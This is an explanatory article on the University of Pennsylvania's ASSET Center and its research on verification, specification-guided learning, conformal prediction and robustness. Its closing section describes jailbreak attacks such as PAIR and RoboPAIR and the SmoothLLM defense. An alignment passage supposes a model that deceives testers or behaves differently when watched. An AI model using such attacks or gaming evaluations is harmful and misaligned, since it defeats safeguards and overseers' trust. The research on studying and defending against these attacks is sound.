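# The ASSET Center at the University of Pennsylvania and its research on safe, explainable and trustworthy AI

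## How the ASSET Center began, who works in it and who pays

The ASSET Center is a research center in the engineering school of the University of Pennsylvania (Penn), in Philadelphia. The name stands for "AI-enabled Systems: Safety, Explainability and Trustworthiness". Its members study how to make AI systems reliable enough, and their reasoning clear enough, for people to depend on them in hospitals, cars and homes. The computer scientist Rajeev Alur has directed the center since it opened in the summer of 2022, and by late 2023 more than 40 faculty members and 50 students had joined, according to a profile on the center's website. Members stay in their own departments and run their own research groups. The center brings them together through fellowships for doctoral students, small grants for joint projects, a weekly seminar and occasional symposia.

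Penn set up the center within a larger program, the Innovation in Data Engineering and Science (IDEAS) initiative, which also covers AI for scientific discovery and AI modeled on biology. The center took on a problem that comes from how engineers build machine-learning models. Programmers can read the rules they write for ordinary software, but training sets a model's rules from data, as many numbers that nobody can read as reasons for its output.

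The founding announcement, the ASSET Center's *About ASSET*, gives three aims. Safety means that a system makes correct decisions, such as stopping at a red light, and responds sensibly when it lacks information, has made a mistake or meets an ambiguous situation. Explainability means that people can find out how the input caused the decision. Trustworthiness, in Alur's account, depends on who is trusting the system. A patient whose device makes its own decisions about delivering medication may care most about safety, while a clinician, who has to understand the reasons behind a diagnosis, may care more about explanations. If that is right, a device could satisfy the patient and still be useless to the clinician, so a single score isn't enough to certify a medical system as trustworthy.

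The center turned to medicine first, with workshops such as "Patient-facing trustworthy AI: Is it a pipe-dream?". Six seed grants for medical projects followed in 2024, according to the ASSET Center's *News* page. Alur is also a co-principal investigator on a project funded by the federal health research agency ARPA-H, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian.

### Alur and formal verification

Alur spent about thirty years applying formal methods to ordinary computer systems before turning to systems built with machine learning. Much of the center's work uses two ideas from that field. A specification is a statement of what a system must or must not do, written precisely enough for a computer to check. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system meets its specification in every case the model covers. Testing is weaker because it covers only some of the cases.

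Alur's best-known contribution, made with David Dill in the early 1990s, is the timed automaton, which makes such a proof possible when time matters. An automaton is a diagram of the states a system can be in and the moves between them. A timed automaton adds clocks that all run at the same speed. A move can reset a clock to zero, and some moves are allowed only while a clock is below or above a set limit.

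Suppose an infusion pump must sound an alarm within 5 seconds of a blockage. The pump checks the pressure in the line at most 3 seconds after the blockage, and the alarm starts within 2 seconds of the check. One clock starts at the blockage and another at the pressure check. A tester can't try every possible delay, because there are infinitely many. Alur and Dill grouped together clock readings whose differences don't affect the system's behavior. If every limit in the design is a whole number of seconds, readings of 2.3 and 2.7 on a single clock allow the same moves, so one check covers both. One clock with limits up to 5 has just 12 groups: the six exact values from 0 to 5, the five gaps between them, and everything above 5. With two clocks, the groups must also record which clock will reach its next whole second first. That makes more groups, but still a finite number, so a program can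 check them all. If the designer lets the alarm take 3 seconds to start instead of 2, the program will find the case in which it sounds 6 seconds after the blockage.

This work is a large part of why Alur won the 2024 Knuth Prize, a career award for research on the foundations of computer science. The citation, SIGACT's *2024 Knuth Prize*, also covers hybrid automata and syntax-guided synthesis. Hybrid automata include quantities that change continuously, such as speed or temperature, and engineers now use ideas from them in standard modeling tools such as Simulink. In syntax-guided synthesis, a program searches for code that meets a logical specification.

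The proof about the pump's diagram applies to the real pump only as far as the diagram is right. Proving something about a neural network is much harder, because nobody draws its states by hand and a requirement such as "do not hit a pedestrian" has no obvious translation into a condition on camera pixels. Alur has responded by bringing logic into the learning itself. He explains on his own page that learned systems now make decisions in driverless cars and medical devices, and that such uses need guarantees.

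Alur leads a project on kitchen robots with three colleagues from the center: Osbert Bastani, who works between programming languages and machine learning; Dinesh Jayaraman, a roboticist; and Eric Wong, who studies robustness. Work began in October 2023. The ASSET Center's *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* describes a plan to train a robot to cook pasta and set a table from logical specifications of what must happen, in what order, and what must never happen. The team would attach visual examples to the words in those specifications so that the robot can recognize when water is boiling or when it has spilled some. The plan also includes estimates of uncertainty, monitoring while the robot works, and stress tests that try to make it fail in the laboratory first. The approach is recognizably Alur's older method, but it is much harder to apply here because the robot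 has to learn from pictures what the terms of the specification refer to.

Alur was still the center's director as of August 2026, according to the contact details on the ASSET Center's *Publications* page. Some Penn pages, including Penn Engineering's *Faculty Directory*, now call him the "Founding Director".

### The faculty and the neighboring centers

The ASSET Center's *People* page lists members by research area. By far the most common area is machine learning with guarantees of fairness, privacy, robustness or safety. The others are explainability, human-centered design, AI for healthcare, the analysis of AI systems for assurance, and neurosymbolic learning, which combines neural networks with explicit logical rules. Most members come from computer science or electrical and systems engineering, with some from statistics, mechanical engineering and medicine.

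The members, together with the professors who advise the center's fellows, fall roughly into these groups:

- **Formal methods and programming languages:** Alur, Bastani, Mayur Naik and Stephan Zdancewic.
- **Learning theory, fairness and uncertainty:** Michael Kearns, Aaron Roth, Surbhi Goel and Hamed Hassani.
- **Robotics and control:** Jayaraman, George Pappas, Nikolai Matni and Insup Lee.
- **Robustness and explanation:** Wong and René Vidal, who also holds a post in radiology.
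- **Language and people's use of AI:** Chris Callison-Burch, Mark Yatskar, Lyle Ungar and Danaë Metaxa.

The boundaries are loose. Lee's students, for example, work on both autonomous vehicles and glaucoma.

ASSET also overlaps with its neighboring centers. Its parent program is IDEAS, whose director, Vidal, also co-chairs Penn AI, which gathers AI work from across the university. The PRECISE Center studies embedded computing, the computers inside machines such as cars and medical devices. The GRASP Lab does robotics. The Warren Center works on networks and data, and Penn Engineering's *Affiliated Centers + Institutes* lists Kearns as its director. Bastani belongs to ASSET, PRECISE and a third center for machine learning, and Alur is also a member of PRECISE. In September 2025, ASSET, IDEAS, the Warren Center and Penn AI were among the hosts of a joint research day with thirteen faculty talks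 (*Weekly Media Update*, 2025). Penn Engineering's faculty also teach a new bachelor's degree in AI, the first in the Ivy League.

This overlap makes it hard to say which results belong to the center. A member's paper may be funded by a grant to another center or by a federal award, or it may build on work the member began before 2022.

### Where the money comes from

The center's largest publicized funder is Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing company. In April 2024 AWS gave $700,000 for ten doctoral students, Melissa Pappas (2024) reported in *Penn Engineering Ph.D. Students Receive Funding from Amazon to Advance Trustworthy AI*. It gave $840,000 for twelve students in 2025 and again in 2026, bringing the total for the three rounds to $2.38 million, or $70,000 per student. Alur has dated the program's start to about 2023, so there was probably an earlier round. The two extra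 places came from AWS's Automated Reasoning group, which wanted research where logic and AI meet, the ASSET Center explained when it announced the 2025 fellows. This area is close to Alur's own specialty.

For the 2024 round, faculty members nominated students and a committee of the center chose among them, with input from AWS. Kearns and Roth, who advised two of the 2024 students, are also Amazon Scholars, academics who work for Amazon part-time. The students' topics show little sign that Amazon steered them toward its products. One student was auditing how social-media feeds select news, and another was building explanations for surgeons and cosmologists.

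Not all the fellows' topics concern safety in a narrow sense. The 2024 fellows included a student reconstructing three-dimensional scenes, and the 2025 group included one who designs clustering algorithms for very large datasets. The fellowships support good doctoral research in and around trustworthy AI, so not all of the $2.38 million is spending on AI safety. The 2026 fellows' topics fit the center's name more closely. According to the center's list, several students work on uncertainty, one looks for the concepts that large models represent internally, and others study AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision.

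Other companies can join as affiliates for $20,000 a year, or $2,000 for an early-stage start-up. According to the ASSET Center's *Industry Affiliates* page, members learn about ongoing results early through direct contact with researchers, can attend the seminar, reading groups and an annual industry day, get access to students for recruiting, and are acknowledged on the website. A company that wants particular research done can pay more, typically $100,000 to support one doctoral student for a year. It can then pick from topics that faculty propose, or propose its own problem and have the center look for someone interested in it.

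The published terms do not offer a company ownership of the results, exclusive use of them or any right to hold back a publication, although a separate contract for a sponsored project could add conditions. Nor do they offer to certify that the company's products are safe. Some of what the fee buys is available without paying it, since Penn posts the seminars publicly, many with a video link. The main advantage is probably early contact with students, but the returns from that are uncertain. Of the 19 former members of the center whose current jobs appear in its *ASSET Alumni* list, 13 work at universities or similar institutes and three at companies (Microsoft, Google DeepMind and the start-up Codemod).

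Federal money has a more specific purpose. In 2023 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) started a program called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems with the foundation Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that has long funded work on catastrophic risks from AI. A learning-enabled system is a machine or program with some parts learned from data. The NSF announced that the first round put $10.9 million into 11 projects, an average of about $1 million each. Penn led one, the kitchen robot project, and shares another with the University of California, Berkeley. In the shared project, Matni and George Pappas study how a system in an unfamiliar environment should weigh the risk of acting against the value of what it would learn. The grants went to named investigators, so they pay for research by the center's members but are not the center's own funds.

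### Seminars, symposia and the 2025 workshop

The center's most regular activity is its weekly seminar, which often has outside speakers. Penn AI's *ASSET Seminar feat. Yuanyuan Shi*, for instance, advertised a lunchtime talk in February 2026 by an engineer from the University of California, San Diego. Penn Engineering's archive lists "Symbolic Reasoning in the Age of Large Language Models" as well as talks on auditing AI agents and designing RNA.

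The center's first annual symposium, on October 6, 2023, was about AI in healthcare and drew more than 100 people, including clinicians and computer scientists. The center scheduled a day-long symposium with AWS for September 11, 2026. The ASSET Center's *AWS ASSET Trustworthy AI Symposium* lists a keynote by Byron Cook, a vice president at AWS, followed by talks from faculty and fellows. I could not confirm that the event took place as planned, and a series of Penn Engineering news items from August to November 2026 includes nothing about it.

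A national workshop that Alur organized at Penn on February 26, 2025, best shows how the center's members think about safety. It brought researchers from the NSF program, most trained in control theory or formal methods, together with specialists in machine-learning theory and language models. About 80 people took part. Their report, *Science of Safe AI* (2025), says that researchers have no single concise definition of safety. The participants sorted the definitions they had heard into three kinds.

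Safety with respect to **system states** means that the system stays out of bad situations. This can be defined concretely as a set of permitted states, such as those in which a drone isn't touching the ceiling or a car isn't exceeding the speed limit, or vaguely as "avoiding harm". Of the meanings of safety, the one based on states is closest to Alur's automata and the easiest to check by computer once someone has written the condition down.

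Safety with respect to **adversaries** means that the system keeps working properly when someone tries to make it fail. An attacker might alter an image slightly, plant bad examples in the training data, or write a prompt that bypasses a chatbot's safeguards (a jailbreak, which several of the center's members study). Any claim that a system is safe in this sense depends on a description of what the attacker can do. The participants thought many existing descriptions were too narrow. For example, computer-vision researchers often study tiny mathematical changes to an image, while real cameras have to work in rain and fog.

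Safety with respect to **people** depends on those who use the system or live with it. A machine can meet the other two definitions and still seem unsafe to the person next to it, so the participants tied this kind of safety to explanation. They said the system should be able to communicate what it will do, why, and what its limits are, and that a model that gives a correct prediction for the wrong reasons should count as unsafe.

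A system can have one of the three without the others, and how much each one matters depends on the setting. If a robot spills water, it is a nuisance in a laboratory but may cause an injury in the home of someone who needs care.

The participants also argued that universities have to do this research because companies find it hard to make money from safety and so give it less priority. Amazon pays for much of the center's student research, but this is only weak evidence against the argument, because $840,000 a year is a small sum for one of the world's largest companies.

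### How this differs from alignment research

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Some of them study the danger that a capable model might deceive the people checking it or pursue goals of its own. This danger is mostly missing from the center's agenda, and the summary of *Science of Safe AI* doesn't include it among the open problems. The list of participants includes people from IBM and the software firm Galois, but nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, where a good deal of alignment research takes place.

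The center's members have practical reasons to start with unsafe behavior rather than a model's goals. Researchers can define and measure a collision, but they have no agreed way to identify a goal by examining a neural network. Many failures can also be explained without reference to goals. For example, a car that misreads a foggy road is dangerous even if its software has no harmful goal. A monitor that blocks unsafe moves works regardless of what caused them, so it can be useful long before anyone understands the model behind them.

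Alignment researchers can reply that this works only if someone can write the right specification and if the system behaves the same way in use as it did under test. The two approaches differ most on the second condition. If a system passes 1,000 randomly chosen tests without a failure, and real use resembles the tests, one can be 95% confident that it fails less than about 0.3% of the time. But if the system can tell a test from real use and acts differently, the 1,000 passes are almost no evidence of what it will do once deployed. The workshop's participants knew that statistical guarantees break when conditions change, but they had in mind changes in the weather or in the patients. The problem is harder when the model itself creates the difference between testing and use.

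Still, the two fields have more in common than their vocabularies suggest. The participants called a model unsafe if it is right for the wrong reasons, and alignment researchers have a similar worry about a model that behaves well only while someone is watching. The report cites *Towards guaranteed safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others who take extreme risks seriously. The paper proposes controlling powerful AI with a model of the world, a specification and a proof, which is Alur's method on a much larger scale. One of the first NSF projects, at Harvard, looks for theoretical assurance that generative AI will not stray from its intended behavior "near and long term". Members of Safe AI @ Penn, a student-run group, have worked on representation engineering, a way to read and steer what goes on inside a language model. The workshop's agenda also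 includes this kind of interpretability, as a defense against attacks.

How much the disagreement matters depends on the system. For a small network that steers a vehicle, hidden goals are a remote concern and a proof may be feasible. But alignment researchers worry most about large language models, and the workshop's participants conceded that strong formal bounds on these models are difficult to achieve in practice. As one fallback, the participants suggested building the model into a larger system that contains any harm it does. Some alignment researchers recommend much the same thing because they think the model may be working against its users.

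## Guarantees for controllers and predictions that are learned from data

A small network that steers a vehicle is about the easiest case for a proof, and several of the center's members attempted one a few years before the center opened. Their tool, *Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018), checks a neural network controller, which reads sensor values and chooses a machine's next action, together with the machine it controls. Earlier tools could prove facts only about the network itself, such as that its steering command stays below 10 degrees for a given range of inputs. Such a proof doesn't show whether the car will hit a wall, because each command moves the car and so changes what the network reads next.

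### Verisig and the racing car

The method uses a property of the sigmoid, the S-shaped function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) that each neuron in such a network applies to its input. The sigmoid's slope depends only on its value s, since s′ = s(1 − s), so a differential equation can compute the neuron's output. For a neuron with input x, a variable g starts at 0.5 and changes at the rate x·g(1 − g). After one unit of time, g equals σ(x). With an input of 2, g rises from 0.5 to 0.88, which is the neuron's output.

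All the neurons in a layer can run this way at once, and their final values set up the equations for the next layer. The whole network becomes a hybrid automaton, a kind of model that Alur had helped develop for machines long before. The car's motion already has that form, so the network and the car can be combined into one system. A program called Flow* then computes a region containing every state the system can reach from a range of starting points. If the region stays clear of the walls, the car is safe from every one of those starting points. The region is always somewhat too large, so if it touches a wall, the car may be unsafe or the estimate may be too loose.

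Ivanov and colleagues first tried this on Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a weak car must rock its way out of a valley. The usual test requires an average score of 90 over 100 trials. Using Verisig, they proved that the car would score at least 90 from every starting point in 95% of the range. The proof failed at the left edge, where they found a starting point from which the car scored only 88.

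Guarantees were harder to obtain for a real machine. In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) used the F1/10 car (now called F1TENTH), a small autonomous racing car that senses walls with LiDAR, a scanner that measures distance along many laser rays. The car had to drive for seven seconds around a right-angled hallway corner, starting anywhere in a 20-centimeter range, without coming within 30 centimeters of a wall. The team trained networks with two layers of 64 or 128 neurons and gave them distance readings from 21, 41 or 61 rays.

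Verisig could handle about 40 rays, while a full scan has 1,081. Even the one success with 41 rays was incomplete, because verification did not finish within 24 hours for 2 of the 100 pieces into which the team had divided the starting range. The other 98 took more than three hours each on average, for a total of about two weeks of processor time to verify a seven-second drive. The network accounted for around a tenth of the verification time. Most of the rest was spent on the car and its sensor, since a ray near a corner may hit either of two walls and the tool has to follow both possibilities.

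The team then ran the twelve 21-ray controllers in a real hallway with the same dimensions, ten times each with most shiny surfaces covered and ten times with the hallway as it was. Seven of the twelve had a proof. Adding up the runs by training algorithm (DDPG or the newer TD3) gives this:

| Controllers | Safe runs, shiny surfaces covered | Safe runs, ordinary hallway |
|---|---|---|
| TD3, with a proof (5) | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
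| TD3, no proof (1) | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| DDPG, with a proof (2) | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| DDPG, no proof (4) | 36 of 40 | 20 of 40 |

After Ivanov and colleagues covered the surfaces, controllers with a proof were safe in 64 of 70 runs and controllers without one in 45 of 50, practically the same rate. They concluded that verification was strongly correlated with safe behavior in these runs, but the table supports a weaker conclusion, that the model of the car was fairly accurate when the sensor worked.

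In the ordinary hallway, the sensor often failed. A ray that hits a shiny surface can bounce away, and the car then reads open space where there is a wall. The proof didn't cover such readings, and two controllers with a proof crashed in 18 of 20 runs. In these runs, the training algorithm predicted safety much better than the proof did. To complete the proof for those two controllers, the team had to cut the starting range into pieces of 0.2 centimeters instead of 0.5. This was a warning sign, because it suggests that small changes in the input had large effects on the steering. But both controllers were trained with DDPG, so the evidence can't separate the effect of the training algorithm from the effect of this sensitivity.

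The team produced similar crashes in simulation by deleting five rays near the corner. The fault was therefore easy to model, but none of the training methods they tried produced a controller that could handle it.

Later work has improved both the tool and the model. Verisig 2.0, released by the same group in 2021, computes tighter regions and spreads the work over many processors. *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2022) adds random noise to each of the 21 rays and estimates the risk of a collision from sampled runs, giving up a proof that covers all cases for a more realistic sensor. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) returns to the problem of reflections, using a model of the sensor's faults learned from real scans. These changes bring the model closer to the real car, but the proof still doesn't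 cover faults that are absent from the scans.

### Learning from a written task

Verisig checks a controller after training. Alur and Bastani also worked on building the specification into training, again starting before 2022. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and gradually learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions that earn higher rewards. Someone has to design the rewards, and a badly designed one can teach a robot to score well without doing its job.

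*A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani, 2020) introduces SPECTRL, a language in which users write down the task to be learned. It has four constructions: achieve a condition, do a task while ensuring that a condition always holds, do one task and then another, or do either of two tasks. For example, a user could instruct a drone to reach point q and then point p while avoiding a building and keeping some fuel.

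The software turns this into a reward by scoring each part. Reaching a point scores 1 minus the distance to it, and avoiding the building scores the drone's smallest distance from it. When several conditions must all hold, the lowest score counts. The reward is positive exactly when the drone has done the whole task. Suppose the drone gets within 0.2 of q (a score of 0.8) and within 0.4 of p (0.6), never comes closer than 0.3 to the building, and finishes with 0.5 units of fuel. Its reward is 0.3, and the only way to raise it is to fly wider around the building.

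The drone also needs a memory, because at the same position it should fly toward q before reaching it and toward p afterwards. SPECTRL builds a small automaton, the task monitor, which records the finished steps and the scores so far. SPECTRL also gives partial credit for unfinished tasks, so the drone can learn without first completing a whole task by luck. The learned policies succeeded at least 97% of the time on every task in the team's benchmark.

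Long tasks were still a problem because SPECTRL trains one policy for the whole task. Its successor, DiRL, splits the task up. *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a robot in a building of nine rooms. The robot starts in the bottom-left room and has to visit either the top-left or the bottom-right room, then the top-right one, while avoiding an obstacle. DiRL represents this task as a graph with these rooms as nodes and the four possible trips between them as edges. It learns a separate policy for each edge and estimates how often that policy succeeds.

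Choosing a route is then ordinary path-finding. If the trip to the top-left room works 90% of the time and the next trip 80%, the route works 72% of the time. DiRL sets the weight of each edge to the negative logarithm of its success rate, so adding weights is equivalent to multiplying success rates. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths, can then look for the route with the lowest total weight. In the example, there is no direct way from the bottom-right room to the top-right one. The written task doesn't include this information, but the policy for that edge keeps failing, so the edge gets a high weight.

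DiRL trains a policy only when the search has to evaluate it, and starts training from the places where the previous policy leaves the robot. In a 16-room building with five tasks of increasing length, DiRL learned all five, while none of the competing methods got past the second. The amount of training it needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the graph. DiRL assumes that the simulator can restart from any state it has visited, which a real robot can't do. It also commits to one route, even when the best route depends on where the robot is in a room.

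Both tools also need someone to supply a test for each condition, such as whether the gripper is close to the block. This is easy in a simulator that reports every position, but it is the hard part of the kitchen robot project. The ASSET Center's *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* writes that robot's task as "Always (not spill) and Eventually (cooked pasta)". *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (2025) addresses a different problem, which is that some specifications are too coarse to guide learning. Its software, AutoSpec, adds intermediate detail to a SPECTRL specification while ensuring that any run that satisfies the new version also satisfies the original.

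### Why some specifications allow no general guarantee

Success on a benchmark does not guarantee success on the next task. When later rewards count less than earlier ones, some learning algorithms offer a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee, which means that one can calculate, from the size of the problem alone, how much practice is enough to make a nearly optimal policy very likely. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) proves that no learning algorithm can offer this guarantee for all safety specifications, or for all specifications of the form "eventually reach the goal".

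*Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 tutorial by the same four researchers (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues), explains the result with an abstract example, which one can picture as a robot in a room with two doors. The robot has to get out eventually. It can keep trying door A or move to door B, but once it moves it can't go back. One door opens once in a million tries and the other never opens. A robot that keeps trying the right door is certain to get out eventually. But if it practices 1,000 times on each door, it has only about a 0.1% chance of seeing either one open. Its experience will almost certainly be the same whichever door works, so it will learn the same policy in both cases and fail in one of them. More practice wouldn't provide a guarantee, because for any number of tries fixed in advance, the working door could open even more rarely.

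A deadline does make the guarantee possible. If the robot has only 100 tries to get out, the right door gives it a 0.01% chance and the wrong door none, so choosing the wrong one barely lowers its chance of escape. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021), which appeared at the same time, shows that the guarantee is possible for exactly those specifications that a fixed number of steps can settle. This restriction is acceptable for most machines, since a robot that cooks pasta, for example, is useful only if it finishes in a reasonable time. It matters more for safety, where people often want a guarantee that something will never happen. Engineers can get a guarantee only for a period they choose in advance, such as 10,000 hours of operation.

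They can also get a weaker guarantee that has no deadline. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026), co-written by Suguman Bansal, formerly of Penn, gives an algorithm that guesses the probability of the rarest event and halves the guess at every stage. By stage 20 the guess is below one in a million, which is small enough for the two doors. The paper proves that from some stage onward the algorithm will produce only optimal policies. Nobody can tell from the algorithm's output whether it has reached that stage, so an engineer can't use the guarantee to decide when it is safe to stop training.

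### Prediction sets and the decisions based on them

Many learned systems only make a prediction, such as a diagnosis, and a person or another program acts on it. For these systems, the center's members rely heavily on conformal prediction, which statisticians elsewhere introduced in the late 1990s. It can turn any model's single answer into a set of answers that contains the true one at a chosen rate.

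Suppose a hospital wants the set to miss the true diagnosis at most 10% of the time. It takes 99 past patients whose diagnoses are known and whose data were not used to train the model. For each patient, it computes a score equal to 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis. It sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest as its threshold. If the threshold is 0.80, the set for a new patient includes every diagnosis to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.20. If the model gives 70% to bronchitis, 22% to pneumonia and 5% to heart failure, the set is bronchitis and pneumonia.

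The threshold is the 90th score because the new patient brings the total to 100. If all 100 patients come from the same population in no special order, the new patient's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. In general, with n past cases and an error target of α, the threshold is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, but a poor model will produce large sets.

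The guarantee is an average because the argument assumes a patient drawn at random. Out of 1,000 patients, the sets might contain the correct answer for 882 of 900 routine cases and only 18 of 100 rare ones, and the total would still be 90%. The guarantee also depends on new patients resembling the old ones. If the hospital buys a different scanner and the model performs worse on the new images, high scores become more common and the ranks are no longer equally likely.

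A doctor with a set of possible diagnoses still has to choose a treatment. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025), Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, including Roth and Hassani, conclude that prediction sets suit decision-makers who care more about avoiding bad outcomes than about the average. Such a person should find the worst outcome of each action within the set and pick the action whose worst outcome is best. Suppose the set contains pneumonia and bronchitis, and bronchitis is much more likely. On a scale of 0 to 10, antibiotics are worth 8 if the patient has pneumonia and 5 if it is bronchitis, while sending the patient home is worth 0 for pneumonia and 10 for bronchitis. A doctor going by the average would send the patient home. The cautious rule chooses antibiotics, which are worth at least 5 whenever the set contains the true diagnosis.

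Kiyani and colleagues proved that this rule is the best one for someone who knows only how often the sets contain the truth. They also proved that a cautious decision-maker does as well with sets as with full probabilities, if the sets are designed around the values of the outcomes. In their tests on medical diagnosis and recommendations, sets designed this way led to better outcomes than other conformal methods at the same level of risk.

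But a guarantee on the average can hold even when one action is dangerous. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 patients get medication and 57 of them do badly, while 50 get surgery and 40 of them do badly. The overall failure rate is 9.7%, within a 10% target, although surgery fails four times in five. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires the guarantee to hold separately for the patients who receive each treatment. This is difficult because the prediction sets determine who gets surgery, so adjusting them to make surgery safer also changes who gets it.

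Their algorithm handles this by calibrating a separate threshold for each action. On two real datasets, it substantially reduced the error rates for individual actions with little loss in the quality of the outcomes. It only works for a limited list of actions, and it can be overcautious, choosing a default treatment when a specialized one would have been fine. Its guarantee is still more useful to hospitals than an average across all treatments, because a surgeon has to justify the specific operation. But the guarantee is still an average within the surgery group, and it assumes that future patients resemble past ones.

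Some members have built detectors for inputs that break this assumption, known as out-of-distribution inputs. Insup Lee's group published iDECODe in early 2022 for single inputs such as images, and CODiT later that year for sequences such as video from a car. Both train a network on ordinary data to handle known changes, such as a rotated image or a reversed clip, and treat unusually large errors as a sign that the input is strange. Comparing the error with those on calibration cases fixes the rate of false alarms at, say, 5%, but doesn't guarantee how many strange inputs the detector catches. Control barrier functions let a controller respond as danger approaches. The function is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of safety, and the controller must never let it fall too fast. If the function is the distance to a wall in meters, a typical rule lets a robot approach at 1 meter per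 second from 1 meter away, but only at 0.1 meters per second from 0.1 meters away. In 2020 Alexander Robey, Nikolai Matni and others showed how to learn such a function from expert demonstrations, and under what conditions on the data it is valid. Their method, like Verisig's proofs, depends on an accurate model of how the machine moves.

Other affiliated faculty have used statistics to make vague-sounding requirements precise enough to check. In 2017 Kearns, Roth and two colleagues pointed out that a lender could approve half of all men, half of all women and half of each of two racial groups while rejecting every Black woman and every white man. They defined fairness over a very large number of overlapping subgroups and gave an algorithm for enforcing it. Gaussian differential privacy, which Roth developed in 2019 with Jinshuo Dong and the Penn statistician Weijie Su, measures how hard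 it is to tell from published results whether one person's data went into them. It compares this to the difficulty of telling which of two bell curves a single draw came from. If the curves are one standard deviation apart, an attacker who accepts a 5% false-positive rate can detect a person who is in the data only 26% of the time. In 2024 Su and others applied similar reasoning to watermarks, hidden statistical patterns that a language model can leave in its text. Their tests use a quantity that has the same distribution for all human writing, whatever its subject or style, so a teacher could cap the rate of false accusations at 1% and then choose the test that misses the least machine-written text.

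## Defending language models and robots against jailbreaks

The guarantees behind prediction sets depend on new inputs resembling old ones, but an attacker will look for inputs that don't. Before the center opened, Hassani, Pappas and others at Penn studied this problem in models that classify images or predict numbers. They asked how much accuracy on ordinary inputs a model must lose to resist an attacker.

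### What resistance costs in accuracy

The simplest case is linear regression, where a model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If the correct weight for one input is 2, an attacker who can change that input by 0.5 can move the prediction by 1. Cutting the weight to 1.5 reduces that shift to 0.75, but makes predictions for untouched inputs too close to zero. *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani, 2020) proved that when the inputs follow a bell curve, the best compromise is always to shrink all the true weights by the same factor. The factor depends on the attacker's strength and on how much the designer cares about ordinary errors. Even unlimited data and computing power would not remove the trade-off.

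Part of the accuracy lost in making a model robust comes from guarding against every disturbance. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) required a model to resist most disturbances instead of all of them. The designer picks a tolerance, such as 1%, and the model may fail on up to that share of the small changes around each image. They proved that in some settings with many input variables, this weaker requirement does not reduce ordinary accuracy. On a standard set of small photographs, their method beat the alternatives by six percentage points in resistance to 99% of disturbances. Alexander Robey, then a doctoral student at Penn, later made this work a chapter of a thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025).

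The weaker requirement suits sensor noise but not attackers, who search for a model's weak spots and need only one input from the remaining 1% to succeed.

Attackers have far more options against language models, because a prompt can contain anything. In 2023 Robey, Hassani, Pappas, Wong and others built PAIR, a program that got past the safeguards of leading chatbots without access to their internal workings. RoboPAIR later exposed the same weakness in robots run by language models. The robots ignored their safeguards "without exception", according to a news report that the ASSET Center shared.

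### SmoothLLM

Some jailbreaks add a string of odd characters to a harmful request. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, found that such a string usually stops working when a few of its characters change, while an ordinary question can survive a few typos. Their defense uses this difference in four steps:

1. Make several copies of the input.
2. In each copy, replace a fixed share of the characters, such as 10%, with random ones.
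3. Run the language model on every copy.
4. Label each answer as harmful or acceptable with an automatic judge, take the majority verdict, and return one of the answers that agree with it.

The defense works with any language model, including one available only over the internet, and it doesn't need to detect whether an input contains an attack.

Let α be the probability that a single altered copy defeats the attack, and N the number of copies. The probability that the defense succeeds is the sum of

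C(N, t) · α^t · (1 − α)^(N − t)

over every t from N/2 (rounded up) to N, where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With five copies and α = 0.8, the chance that exactly three copies defeat the attack is 0.205. For four it is 0.410 and for five 0.328, so the majority succeeds with a probability of about 0.94. Ten copies raise this to 0.99. But if α is only 0.4, five copies succeed with a probability of 0.32, which is worse than using one. Voting helps only if a typical copy already defeats the attack.

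To calculate α, Robey and colleagues assumed that an attack fails exactly when at least k characters of its string have changed. Their average prompt for Llama 2, an open model from Meta, had 168 characters, including 95 in the attack string. Changing 10% of the prompt alters 16 characters, about nine of them in the attack string. If k is 5, the attack fails on nearly every copy. A jailbreak written in ordinary sentences may have no such k, because a language model can often understand text with typos as well as a person can.

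In the original tests, one attack that used odd characters succeeded on 98% of harmful requests to Vicuna, another open model, and on 51% of those to Llama 2. SmoothLLM cut these rates to 14% and 3% with two copies, and to below 1% for both models with eight or more. The profile on the ASSET Center's website describes a drop from 80% to less than 1% for "certain types" of jailbreak. But against PAIR, which doesn't depend on odd characters, SmoothLLM only halved the success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4.

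The defense multiplies the computation for every request by the number of copies, even though nearly all users are harmless. It also makes the answers worse, because the model is answering a misspelled question. With 20 copies and 5% of the characters changed, Llama 2's score on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%, and Vicuna's from 77.4% to 71.9%. A follow-up from an overlapping team, *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024), replaces the typos with changes that keep the meaning. Across three models and three attacks, it balanced safety and answer quality better than the other defenses tested.

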